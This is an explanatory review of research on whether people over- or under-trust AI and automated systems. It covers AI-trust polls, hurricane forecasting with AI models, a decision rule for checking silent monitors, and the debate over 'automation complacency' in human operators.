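Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalyzed the third of these studies, which asked 401 people how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the previous six months. The overall link between low AI knowledge and greater use held up, but it came mainly from image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps. For each additional standard deviation of AI knowledge, the odds of having used such a tool were 32% lower. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, they were 6% lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. However, a link between low knowledge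 and frequent use of writing assistants appeared when Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's control variables, so it is uncertain whether the link extends to these tools.

The large surveys also suggest little connection between knowledge and chatbot use. Daily users scored one point above the average in the Rutgers survey, and users in the Searchlight data were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% versus 52%). People can also use a tool without overrating it, for example by trying an image generator out of curiosity while expecting very little.

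### Overrating what AI adds to one's own work

People can also overestimate how much time AI saves them. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as naming Olympic medalists or adding 27 and 56. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and other people then did the tasks. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds per task, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds, too small to distinguish from zero. On the easier versions, the chatbot made people about 10 seconds slower.

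People predicted quite accurately how long they would take on their own, but with AI they expected to finish in 43 seconds and took 86. They seem to have overlooked the time it takes to write a prompt and read the reply.

Using AI made this worse. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two without it, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for the next tasks. Those who had used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others. They were also more likely to believe that AI was faster. The effect was measured in a single session, so it doesn't show what happens over months of use.

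These results are weak evidence about long tasks, where AI can save hours. They also concern speed and effort, not whether people overrate the accuracy of their AI-assisted work. Still, someone who overestimates how much time AI saves has a reason to keep using it, and checking its answers would use up some of the time they think they are saving.

### Distrust in polls, unchecked answers in practice

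Many polls find widespread distrust of AI, yet people act on its answers without checking them. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults. The Washington AI Network released the poll in June, and AI companies help sponsor the network's annual gala. Only 16% of respondents trusted AI "a lot" to provide accurate information, but about a quarter said they had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere, and 28% had asked a chatbot about a medical symptom or medication.

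Part of the puzzle comes from how pollsters ask about trust. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked 1,090 adults from a probability-based panel in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI. Only 5% said "a lot", but another 45% said "some". YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026) found that 10% had "a great deal" of trust in AI to provide accurate information and 37% had "a fair amount". So about half of Americans have at least moderate trust in what AI tells them, and a headline about distrust often depends on whether the middle answers are counted as trust. Someone with "some" trust may reasonably follow a recipe from AI without checking it.

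People who distrust AI tend not to use it. In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never used AI in their personal lives. Combining these figures with group sizes suggests that about three in five people who distrust the information never use AI personally, and that about two-thirds of those who do use it trust the information at least somewhat.

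This doesn't explain everything, because even if everyone who trusts AI "a lot" had acted on an unchecked answer, roughly one adult in ten would have done so without trusting it that much. Some of them may have done so because checking is hard. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer survey of 1,036 adults, only 20% said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. Someone who wants an answer now and can't easily check it may use it anyway.

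People can also distrust AI for reasons other than accuracy. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. A person may think a chatbot is usually right about medicine and still dislike the company that runs it. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI, and fewer than one in ten Americans would let it make final decisions on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. People with these concerns may still ask a chatbot about a rash.

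The measure of unchecked use is also less alarming than it looks. Among the 18% of adults who use AI several times a day, 58% had acted on an unchecked answer in the past week. Yet the Washington AI Network also reported that 34% of daily users always check, compared with 15% of all adults. Heavy users have more chances to skip a check. Someone who acts on 30 AI answers a week and checks each with a probability of 95% has about a 79% chance of acting on at least one unchecked answer. The 15% probably also understates how many users always check, because a third of adults had never used a chatbot. If the 15% was calculated from a group that includes them, about 22% of users always check.

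All of these polls rely on what people say they do. Yu and colleagues compared stated preferences with behavior by giving people simple tasks and the option of using a chatbot. One group said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, and a separate group actually used it for 47%. On five of the easiest tasks, about 2% said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% did. The groups were different people, so the study can't show that any one person misjudged their own habits, but it suggests that polls understate how readily people use AI when it is available. A direct test of the puzzle would ask people how much they trust AI and then record how often the same people check its answers.

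### People who underestimate AI

AI is improving so quickly that beliefs about it go out of date. Kinniment and colleagues report that the length of the software tasks AI can do is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, someone whose picture of AI is a year old will underestimate this length by a factor of about ten.

The best data on underestimation come from forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and the public to predict AI's progress. On questions about capabilities, the public agreed with the experts in only 9% of cases, and when the two differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, the experts' forecast of AI's accuracy on complex math problems in 2030 was 25 points higher than the public's.

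Expert opinion is an imperfect standard for judging the public's beliefs, however. The public gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of solving a major mathematical problem by 2030, and the public's forecast was closer to the truth. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems the question covered, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

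A forecast for 2030 also doesn't show what someone thinks AI can do today. *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, tested what people knew about AI's current capabilities. Many respondents recognized that AI could recommend movies and translate correctly, but just under half correctly assessed its ability to deceive humans. Most of the others presumably underrated it or weren't sure.

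It is hard to say how many people have an outdated picture of AI, because pollsters usually ask how often people use it, not when they formed their opinion of it. The share of people who don't use AI gives a rough idea. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) cites a Pew survey of 5,119 people in which 49% of adults used them. Rutgers found that 72% had used a major AI tool at least once. So between about a quarter and a half of American adults have little or no current experience of AI, though some of them will follow the news closely. Some users are also out of date, such as those who tried a chatbot once in 2024 and gave up.

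One bad experience can have a lasting effect. Using their model of human judgment, Vafa and colleagues estimated that people would revise their expectations in 46% of cases after a wrong answer but only 32% after a right one. People also take a mistake on an easy question as a sign that an AI model can't handle hard ones. That inference is sound for a person, but an AI model that gets a trivial question about color wrong may still be good at chemistry. Inouzhe Valdes cites an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed the human alternative.

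Trust in AI has not risen with its capabilities either. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that 36% of Americans do not trust AI at all, up nine points since the previous August, while models became much more capable. Some of that distrust may be about jobs or data centers, but if trust depended on what AI can do, it would more likely have risen.

### Who errs in which direction

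Beliefs about AI differ most clearly between people who use it often and people who don't. Frequent users trust it more and are far more confident in their understanding of it than their test scores justify. They are also the most likely to rely on it too much, if only because they use it so often. People who have never used AI are more likely to underestimate it, although in the Searchlight data many of them share users' belief that it looks up exact answers in a database.

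For other groups, it is much less clear whether trust is too high or too low. In NORC's survey, trust rises with education, from 41% of people with a high school education or less to 61% of those with a bachelor's degree. College graduates also answered more of Searchlight's questions correctly, so their greater trust may be partly justified. More men than women trust AI's information (54% to 46%), which could mean that men overrate it, women underrate it, or both. The polls conflict on age. Morning Consult found that 48% of people aged 65 and over do not trust AI at all, about twice the rate among millennials, while NORC found hardly any difference between people over 60 and those aged 30 to 44 (21% to 20%).

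Trust in AI differs even more between countries. Stanford HAI cites a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 53% of employees trusted AI for work. Trust was far higher in countries such as India, China and Nigeria than in most of Europe and North America, where it was generally between 40% and 48%. But the online samples in some emerging economies leaned toward urban and educated people. Trust ratings also don't measure whether people are right to trust AI, which depends on which systems they use and how well those systems work.

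## When relying on an imperfect system is justified

Every useful automated system fails sometimes, so someone who relies only on perfect machines will have to do nearly everything by hand. Whether relying on a system makes sense depends on how often it fails in the present conditions, how serious a failure would be, and how well the alternative would perform. People seldom work this out and mostly go by how much they trust the machine.

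### What trust in a machine rests on

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) review research on trust between people and ask how much of it applies to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand fully or to watch all the time.

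Lee and See divide the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what the designers built it for. A nurse might trust an infusion pump because it has never given a wrong dose, because the nurse understands how it measures flow, or because the manufacturer designed it for the drug in use.

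Trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. An operator who knows only that a demand forecast has been accurate can't tell whether a heat wave will make it less reliable. Knowing that the model was trained on data from ten mild summers would also give the operator a good reason to be careful if the next one is hot.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe three ways trust can fit a system well or badly. One is calibration, which is how well the overall level of trust matches what the system can do. Calibration can fail through overtrust or distrust.

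Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a detector's reliability falls from 99.9% to 70% but its user's trust falls only from "high" to "fairly high", the user's trust has poor resolution.

Specificity is how closely trust follows the particular function in use (functional specificity) and the particular moment (temporal specificity). The Royal Majesty's officers lacked temporal specificity because their trust in GPS did not change when the antenna cable came loose.

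In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, people were fairly good at functional specificity. A fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. They were worse at adjusting their trust over time. Trust fell and recovered gradually after a fault, with the largest change coming immediately, so it lagged behind the machine's actual condition. People also lost more trust over a small fault with unpredictable effects than over a large constant error. This is reasonable because an operator can correct for a constant error, such as a gauge that always reads ten degrees too high.

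### Why trust and reliance are different things

In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior such as reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since operators who trusted themselves more than the controller tended to work by hand.

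A questionnaire about trust can be a poor guide to what people do. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. In one condition, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected only 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but say this needs more research.

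Reliance also affects trust. Operators can usually judge an automatic controller only while it is running, so those who switch it off may never learn that it has improved. Operators who trust it watch it less and overlook some of its faults, so their trust keeps growing. Both groups can stay wrong for a long time, which is a good reason not to base the timing of checks on how much they trust the machine.

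### When to check a silent monitor

Suppose a monitor sounds an alarm when it detects a fault in a pump. While it is silent, the operator can assume that the pump is fine or check it. Let *p* be the probability of a fault given silence, *L* the loss that a check would avert if there is a fault, and *C* the cost of the check. Skipping the check loses *pL* on average, so the operator should check when *pL* > *C*.

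*L* can be much smaller than the damage a fault would do. A check that finds only half of the faults prevents, on average, half of the loss. A check that uses the same sensor as the monitor may prevent almost none of it, as on the Royal Majesty. *C* includes the other work the operator puts off to make the check.

The probability *p* depends on the base rate of faults *b*, the share of faults the monitor catches *h*, and the share of fault-free hours in which it raises a false alarm *f*:

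*p* = *b*(1 − *h*) / [*b*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

Say a fault occurs in 1 of 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of fault-free hours. It is easiest to count what happens over a million hours:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| No fault | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,970 | 979,030 | 1,000,000 |

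Of the 20,970 hours with an alarm, 990 contain a fault, or about 4.7%. Of the 979,030 hours without an alarm, 10 contain a fault, or about one in 98,000. If an undetected fault costs $5 million and a check would prevent that loss, each check made without an alarm prevents about $51 in losses on average. If a check costs $200, the operator should not check the pump when there is no alarm.

If the monitor catches only 80% of faults in unusual conditions, such as a flood, it misses 200 faults per million hours instead of 10. About one in every 4,900 silent hours then contains a fault, and the expected saving from a check rises to about $1,020. The operator should now check, even though the monitor looks and sounds the same as before.

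The right policy changes well before the catch rate drops to 80%. A check pays for itself once the chance of a hidden fault exceeds 1 in 25,000 ($200 divided by $5 million), which happens when the catch rate falls below about 96%. An operator who believes the rate is 99% when it is 95% is only four points off but has the wrong policy. Two smaller errors can together make the policy wrong too. If the monitor catches 98% of faults and faults are twice as common as the operator thinks, a check is worth slightly more than it costs.

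The case for a check is much stronger when the check is cheap. The grounding of the Royal Majesty cost about $7 million. If comparing GPS with Loran-C took $5 worth of an officer's time and could have prevented that loss, it was worth doing whenever the chance of a hidden GPS failure exceeded 1 in 1.4 million. The ship had already had GPS faults, so the chance was surely higher than that.

The rule compares average costs, which isn't always enough. A small water utility that could not survive a $5 million loss should check more often than average costs alone would justify, and so should anyone whose *L* includes deaths that are hard to price. But a sensible operator following any such rule will sometimes skip a check and miss a fault. Lee and See cite the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that monitoring can be optimal, or "eutactic", if it balances the cost of looking against the probability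 of failure. One missed fault therefore doesn't prove complacency, although people's attention often doesn't follow the rule.

### Why an accurate average isn't enough

Suppose the operator works 2,000 hours a year, of which 100 are in unusual conditions, and that faults are equally common in both. The monitor's overall catch rate is about 98%. At that rate, a check during silence saves only about $100 on average, so an operator who knows the average exactly will never check. The yearly costs show what this operator is missing:

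| Policy while the monitor is silent | Cost of checks | Expected loss from hidden faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | $0 | $195,000 | $195,000 |
| Always check | $392,000 | $0 | $392,000 |
| Check only in unusual conditions | $20,000 | $95,000 | $115,000 |

Checking only in unusual conditions costs the least, but the operator has to recognize those conditions as they arise (temporal specificity). With these numbers, always checking costs twice as much as never checking, so a manager who reacts to one missed fault by ordering a check every hour raises costs.

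### What operators learn from alarms and from silence

The operator in this example should respond to every alarm, even though about 95% of them are false. A 4.7% chance of a $5 million loss is an expected loss of about $236,000, over a thousand times the cost of a check.

The operator's experience suggests otherwise. In a year of 2,000 hours, the monitor sounds about 42 times, and only about two of those alarms are real. The operator sees a false alarm most weeks and learns to distrust the alarm. Missed faults are far rarer. In ordinary conditions, the monitor misses one fault every 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of work. In unusual conditions it misses faults 20 times as often per hour, but with only 100 such hours a year, that also comes to about one every 50 years. So the operator learns to trust silence and could spend a whole career without discovering that silence is less reliable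 during a flood. Deliberate tests or pooled records from many sites would reveal the problem much sooner.

In experiments cited by Lee and See, people responded more slowly to warnings when there were false alarms, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the effect. This suggests that what operators hear about an alarm can matter as much as what they experience, though a false rumor is an awkward model for training. Giving operators the true figures, including the harm a missed fault can cause, would be a better way to persuade them to respond.

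### AI hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Hurricane forecasting is a good example of justified reliance on AI, because forecasters can soon compare each prediction with what the storm did. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, including one from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the center and its partners tested the new tools before using them for operational decisions, and that forecasters spent 2024 and 2025 learning the tools' strengths and weaknesses.

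*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the center scores forecasts. Every six hours during a storm, the center predicts the storm's position and maximum wind speed for up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, it compares these predictions with the "best track", a smoothed reconstruction of what each storm did, and with a simple baseline that uses only past storms' behavior and the current storm's motion. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than the baseline's, which accounts for some seasons being easier to forecast than others. The center compares models only on the same set of forecasts, so omitting difficult storms can't give a model a better score than the others.

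On Atlantic storm tracks 48 hours ahead, the baseline's average error in 2025 was 191 nautical miles. The DeepMind model's was 41.4, a skill of 78%, and the official forecast's was 49.2, a skill of 74%. The average track errors, in nautical miles, were:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, DeepMind | Atlantic, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
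| 48 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 41.1 |
| 72 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 45.3 | 52.6 |
| 120 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 87.3 | 111.9 |

Hogsett says the official forecast is better than any individual model, but these figures don't fully support that for tracks. They also don't compare unaided humans with AI, because the forecasters could consult AI models when writing the official forecasts.

The AI model kept its lead in 2026. Its five-day track forecasts through September 6 were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The Atlantic adds little to this evidence, since it had 10 named storms all season and only one hurricane, Isaias, which came in October, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its three-day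 forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

The people who judge the model are not entirely independent of it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind DeepMind's announcement, lists Cangialosi and Martinez as co-authors, along with James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief who supplied the 2026 figures. However, the center scores every model with the same published formula, which leaves much less room for bias than grading the forecasts by opinion would.

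The forecasters' trust in AI shows good functional specificity. They have reason to trust the DeepMind model more on tracks than on wind speed. Its 48-hour wind errors in 2025 were slightly smaller than those of the official forecasts in the Atlantic (12.3 knots to 13.1) but larger in the eastern Pacific (11.5 to 10.3). *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the model predicted from the start that Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed toward Louisiana. The center's blend of models, however, predicted the storm's strength better. The gap between track and wind speed accuracy was wider for the European weather center's AI model. Local 10 describes its 2025 track forecasts as about as good as DeepMind's, but its wind speed forecasts as worse than the simple baseline.

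Forecasters also need to know when to rely on a model, because its accuracy can change from one run to the next. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the NHC's Dan Brown says that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists decide which ones best capture a given storm and blend them. DeepMind's track for Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped Hawaii in September 2026, jumped around before settling, but its average error was still smaller than that of the official forecast, which moved steadily east.

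Local 10 explains that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency because officials have to order evacuations based on its forecasts. A forecast that swings back and forth every six hours would be hard to act on even if its average error were smaller. This preference for consistency probably explains some of the AI model's lead. Under-reliance may explain some of it too, since people sometimes override systems that are better than they are, but average errors can't be used to tell how much each contributes.

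Trust in these models rests almost entirely on their performance, which is a weakness. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why the model is right "makes us a little uncomfortable". A good record is less reassuring for a storm unlike any in the training data. Forecasters have a partial safeguard because they also run physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere and, as Hogsett points out, make different types of errors. When the two kinds of model disagree, forecasters have reason to look more closely. But according to Brown, the AI models were trained on a baseline built with physics-based models, so the two may share some errors.

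### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative, and it leads operators to check or override the machine too often. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give advice extra weight because a machine produced it, which leads operators to check or override too rarely. Both tendencies lead people away from the checking rule because they change, without good evidence, a person's estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong.

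Ibrahim and colleagues list several possible causes of under-reliance, including past errors by the machine, difficulty understanding it, and people overestimating their own ability. As an example of the last, Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was based on their own behavior and performed exactly as well as they did.

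People can appreciate a system for features that have little to do with its accuracy. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

The same person can show both appreciation and aversion. In research by Dzindolet and colleagues that Lee and See describe, people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids. People who expected a machine to be perfect could also stop using it once they found that it wasn't.

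Abandoning a system after an error can be reasonable rather than a sign of algorithm aversion. If a system has made 10 errors in 1,000 uses, one more raises its estimated error rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%, and dropping it for that alone would be a mistake. One error is stronger evidence against a system that has been used only twice, because it has then failed in half its uses. An unusual type of error also matters, even if it happens only once, because it may be the first sign of model drift.

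Giving up an imperfect system is justified only if the alternative is good enough. Suppose software misjudges the urgency of 6 ambulance calls in 100, and a dispatcher working alone misjudges 10. A dispatcher who stops using the software after its first mistake will make four more errors per 100 calls than the software would. But a dispatcher who accepts every rating, even when they can hear the caller struggling to breathe, will let through some of the software's six errors that a person could have caught.

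## Why people stop checking a system that usually works

A sensible operator skips a check when the effort outweighs the harm it is likely to prevent. Few operators make this calculation, though, and how often they check a machine also depends on how busy they are and whether it has caused problems recently. Psychologists showed this in laboratory experiments in the early 1990s, but they still disagree about whether to call it "complacency".

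### The 1993 engine-monitoring experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, each person had three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered, and switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. The third task, monitoring the engine gauges, was automated. The automated routine normally detected and corrected malfunctions, but when it didn't, the participant was supposed to notice the abnormal reading and press a key.

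The researchers varied how many malfunctions the routine caught. At the high setting, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period (87.5%). At the low setting, it caught nine (56.25%). Some participants had the high setting throughout, some had the low setting throughout, and others had a setting that switched every ten minutes.

Participants with the switching routine detected 82% of the malfunctions the routine missed, but those with the constant routine detected only 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

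The number of failures doesn't explain this gap. The switching routine caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, between the rates for the two constant settings, and the constant group included people whose routine missed nearly half. The people who monitored poorly all had a machine that behaved the same way all session. Workload alone doesn't explain it either. Parasuraman and Riley report in their 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation that people who did all three tasks by hand detected over 70% of the malfunctions.

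People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the gauges were easy enough to read, and people who missed failures in the main experiment were presumably looking at something else.

A routine that misses a malfunction every five minutes, even at its best, would be intolerable in a real cockpit, and its frequent failures remind its supervisor to check it. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman therefore made the automation fail only once per session. People were more likely to miss this failure when they also had the other flight tasks to do, and when it came late in the session rather than early. Most equipment in critical services fails far less often than once in half an hour, so people at work may catch fewer failures than the 1993 detection rates suggest.

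In a later experiment, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays side by side. They failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and a heavier workload made them worse at detecting failures. Misses are usually the more dangerous error in a critical service, and they look the same as normal operation, with no alarm to draw the operator's eye to the display.

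### How attention moves away from the machine

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these results to how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks can't watch them all at once. Neglecting the joystick lets the target drift off center within seconds, while neglecting the automated gauges usually has no effect. The operator therefore shifts attention toward the manual tasks. While the automation works, this does no harm and improves performance on the other tasks, so each uneventful period reinforces the shift.

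In this account, operators pay more attention to the machine after they notice a failure, but not after they miss one that does no immediate harm, because as far as they know, nothing went wrong.

The same account explains why complacency appeared with three tasks but not with one. Someone with only the gauges to watch can check them without neglecting other work, but someone who is also tracking a target with a joystick lets it drift a little with every glance. That loss is immediate and visible, while the benefit is protection against a malfunction that probably hasn't happened. In terms of the checking rule, competing tasks increase what a person loses by checking.

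Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This makes sense if their account is right, because practice with a machine that nearly always works is mostly uneventful. Telling people to be careful may not help much either, though the evidence for this is less direct. Their review says that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Its conclusion about complacency covers only simple practice, so training that deliberately includes failures might still help.

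### A computer model of complacency

Parasuraman and Manzey's account is verbal, so it doesn't specify how fast attention should shift or how much attention one failure should restore. Farrell and Lewandowsky had already tried to be more exact in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). A connectionist model is a computer simulation made of simple linked units, in which experience strengthens some links and weakens others.

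Doing nothing can become a habit. Each time a person sees an abnormal gauge and leaves it to the automation, the link between seeing an abnormal gauge and leaving it alone gets a little stronger. After enough repetitions, the person may leave the gauge alone even when the automation has missed the fault. A period of manual control would strengthen the link between seeing an abnormal gauge and responding to it.

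Farrell and Lewandowsky's model reproduced the basic loss of monitoring, the difference between constant and variable reliability, and the effect of more complex tasks. It also reproduced the benefit of giving the operator control from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) had already reported this benefit in people. Participants monitored better when the system sometimes gave them control, whether it timed this by a model or by the operator's performance.

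Researchers knew all of these effects before Farrell and Lewandowsky built the model, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than predicting something new would have been. A harder test would be to predict how long the benefit of a manual period lasts. An employer would also need to know this before using such periods as a remedy.

### Rare faults are easy to overlook

People can also miss a fault while they are looking for it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as a security officer searches X-ray images of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did.

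This is known as the low-prevalence effect, and it doesn't require a second task or an automated system. People who rarely find anything tend to end their search sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target. Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable. Let *p* be the share of images with a target, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss. To keep the average cost as low as possible, a searcher should report a target when

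(probability of this evidence if there is a target) / (probability of this evidence if there is none) > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*F*/*M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1 when half of the images contain a target and 99 when 1% do. A searcher who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore be much stricter about reporting targets when they are rare. But if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold at 1% is only about 0.1, so the searcher should report a bag even if its image is several times more typical of a harmless bag than of a dangerous one. Laboratory volunteers have little reason to weigh misses so heavily, so their miss rates may not apply exactly to people whose mistakes could kill someone.

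A good automated system can make this problem worse by removing most of the faults before a person looks. Suppose 1% of pipe welds are faulty, and software catches 95% of the faulty ones with no false alarms. Of 10,000 welds, 100 are faulty and the software catches 95, so the 9,905 left for an inspector include five faulty ones, or about one in 2,000. By comparison, Grier (2003) notes that the events people must detect typically make up 2% to 5% of the total in laboratory studies of vigilance, and that the share in real work may be even lower. Better software will leave fewer faults, but the inspector will probably catch a smaller share of them.

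### Is complacency a real phenomenon?

Some researchers accept the experimental results but object to the word "complacency". In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki argue that nobody can call an operator complacent without first saying how often the operator should have checked the system, since even optimal monitoring misses some faults.

Engineers have a standard for how often some readings must be checked. If a reading completes at most *W* cycles per second, slightly more than 2*W* samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. Someone watching a tank whose level rises and falls no faster than once every ten minutes therefore needs to check it a little more often than every five minutes. If they check that often and a valve fails just after a check, complacency did not cause the delay in noticing.

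The 1993 experiments had no such standard, because Parasuraman and colleagues counted how many failures participants detected, not how often they looked. The difference between detection rates of 33% and 82% is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show how often participants should have looked. Some of those who missed failures may have decided, perhaps reasonably, that keeping the target centered was more important.

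*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) goes further and treats complacency as a folk model, an everyday notion presented as science. Dekker and Hollnagel say that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that it can't be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. For example, an investigator might write that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that they missed the warning. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) criticizes Parasuraman and Manzey's model, which links complacency to a loss of situation awareness, for this circular reasoning.

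The charge of circularity is often fair against accident reports but less convincing against the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues assigned people to automation with constant or variable reliability and compared how many failures each group caught. If the two groups had done equally well, that would have counted against the idea that constant reliability produces complacency. Defenders of related concepts, such as trust and situation awareness, similarly reply that researchers can measure them separately from performance, through behavior, physiology and self-reports.

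Researchers can also meet Moray and Inagaki's demand by designing a task with a known set of necessary checks. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person had to look up to verify each diagnosis, so they could count the ones participants skipped. Participants checked too little by this standard, even when the diagnosis was right and skipping checks did no harm. This measure of complacency avoids the circularity because it doesn't depend on whether anyone missed a fault.

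Comparisons with an optimum are harder when people have to divide their attention among several tasks, and the results are mixed. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds the one with the lowest penalty. By this measure, people in earlier research who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient, so the paper concludes that complacency doesn't explain their poor monitoring. That conclusion depends on the penalties in the model, and a larger penalty for missed failures might lead to a different one.

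Whether people divided their attention well in the experiment with three displays depends on the standard used to judge them. The displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, so the worst failed six times as often as the best. Eye-tracking data in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* showed that people spread their attention about equally over all three, and they were about equally good at detecting failures on each. By the simple checking rule, they should have looked more at the display that failed most. In the sampling model's flight simulation, however, the best way to divide attention does not depend on the automation's reliability. If that also holds for three displays, an equal split may have been correct.

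The equal split is also a problem for the attentional account, which suggests that people should look least at the display that gives them the least trouble. People may divide their attention equally because scanning three neighboring displays in turn is easier than keeping track of which one deserves more attention. Eye-tracking research on banks of dials shows that a pointer's position and speed do affect how likely people are to look at a dial, but an automated system's past reliability is not visible on the display in the same way.

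Critics have since questioned the assumptions behind the concept. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that their field has wrongly treated people as unreliable machine parts, when systems work largely because people adapt to situations the designers did not foresee. They recall an irony the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, that engineers automate a task because the machine does it more reliably or cheaply than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

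People adapt to a reliable machine by looking at it less often. This often serves them well, but the experiments show that they can end up checking too little. "Complacency" is a reasonable name for this if whoever uses it can say which checks the person should have made. The word adds little to the explanation of a particular accident, because only calling the crew complacent doesn't establish whether they were too busy, misinformed about the machine's reliability, or unlucky.

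### Supervising AI agents

The older experiments used gauges, but people who supervise AI agents mostly review text and computer code. Research from 2026 suggests that much of the old pattern holds. But most of this research concerns programmers, and it doesn't repeat the 1993 comparison between constant and variable reliability. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reported in June that bank leaders were beginning to worry about workers missing the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

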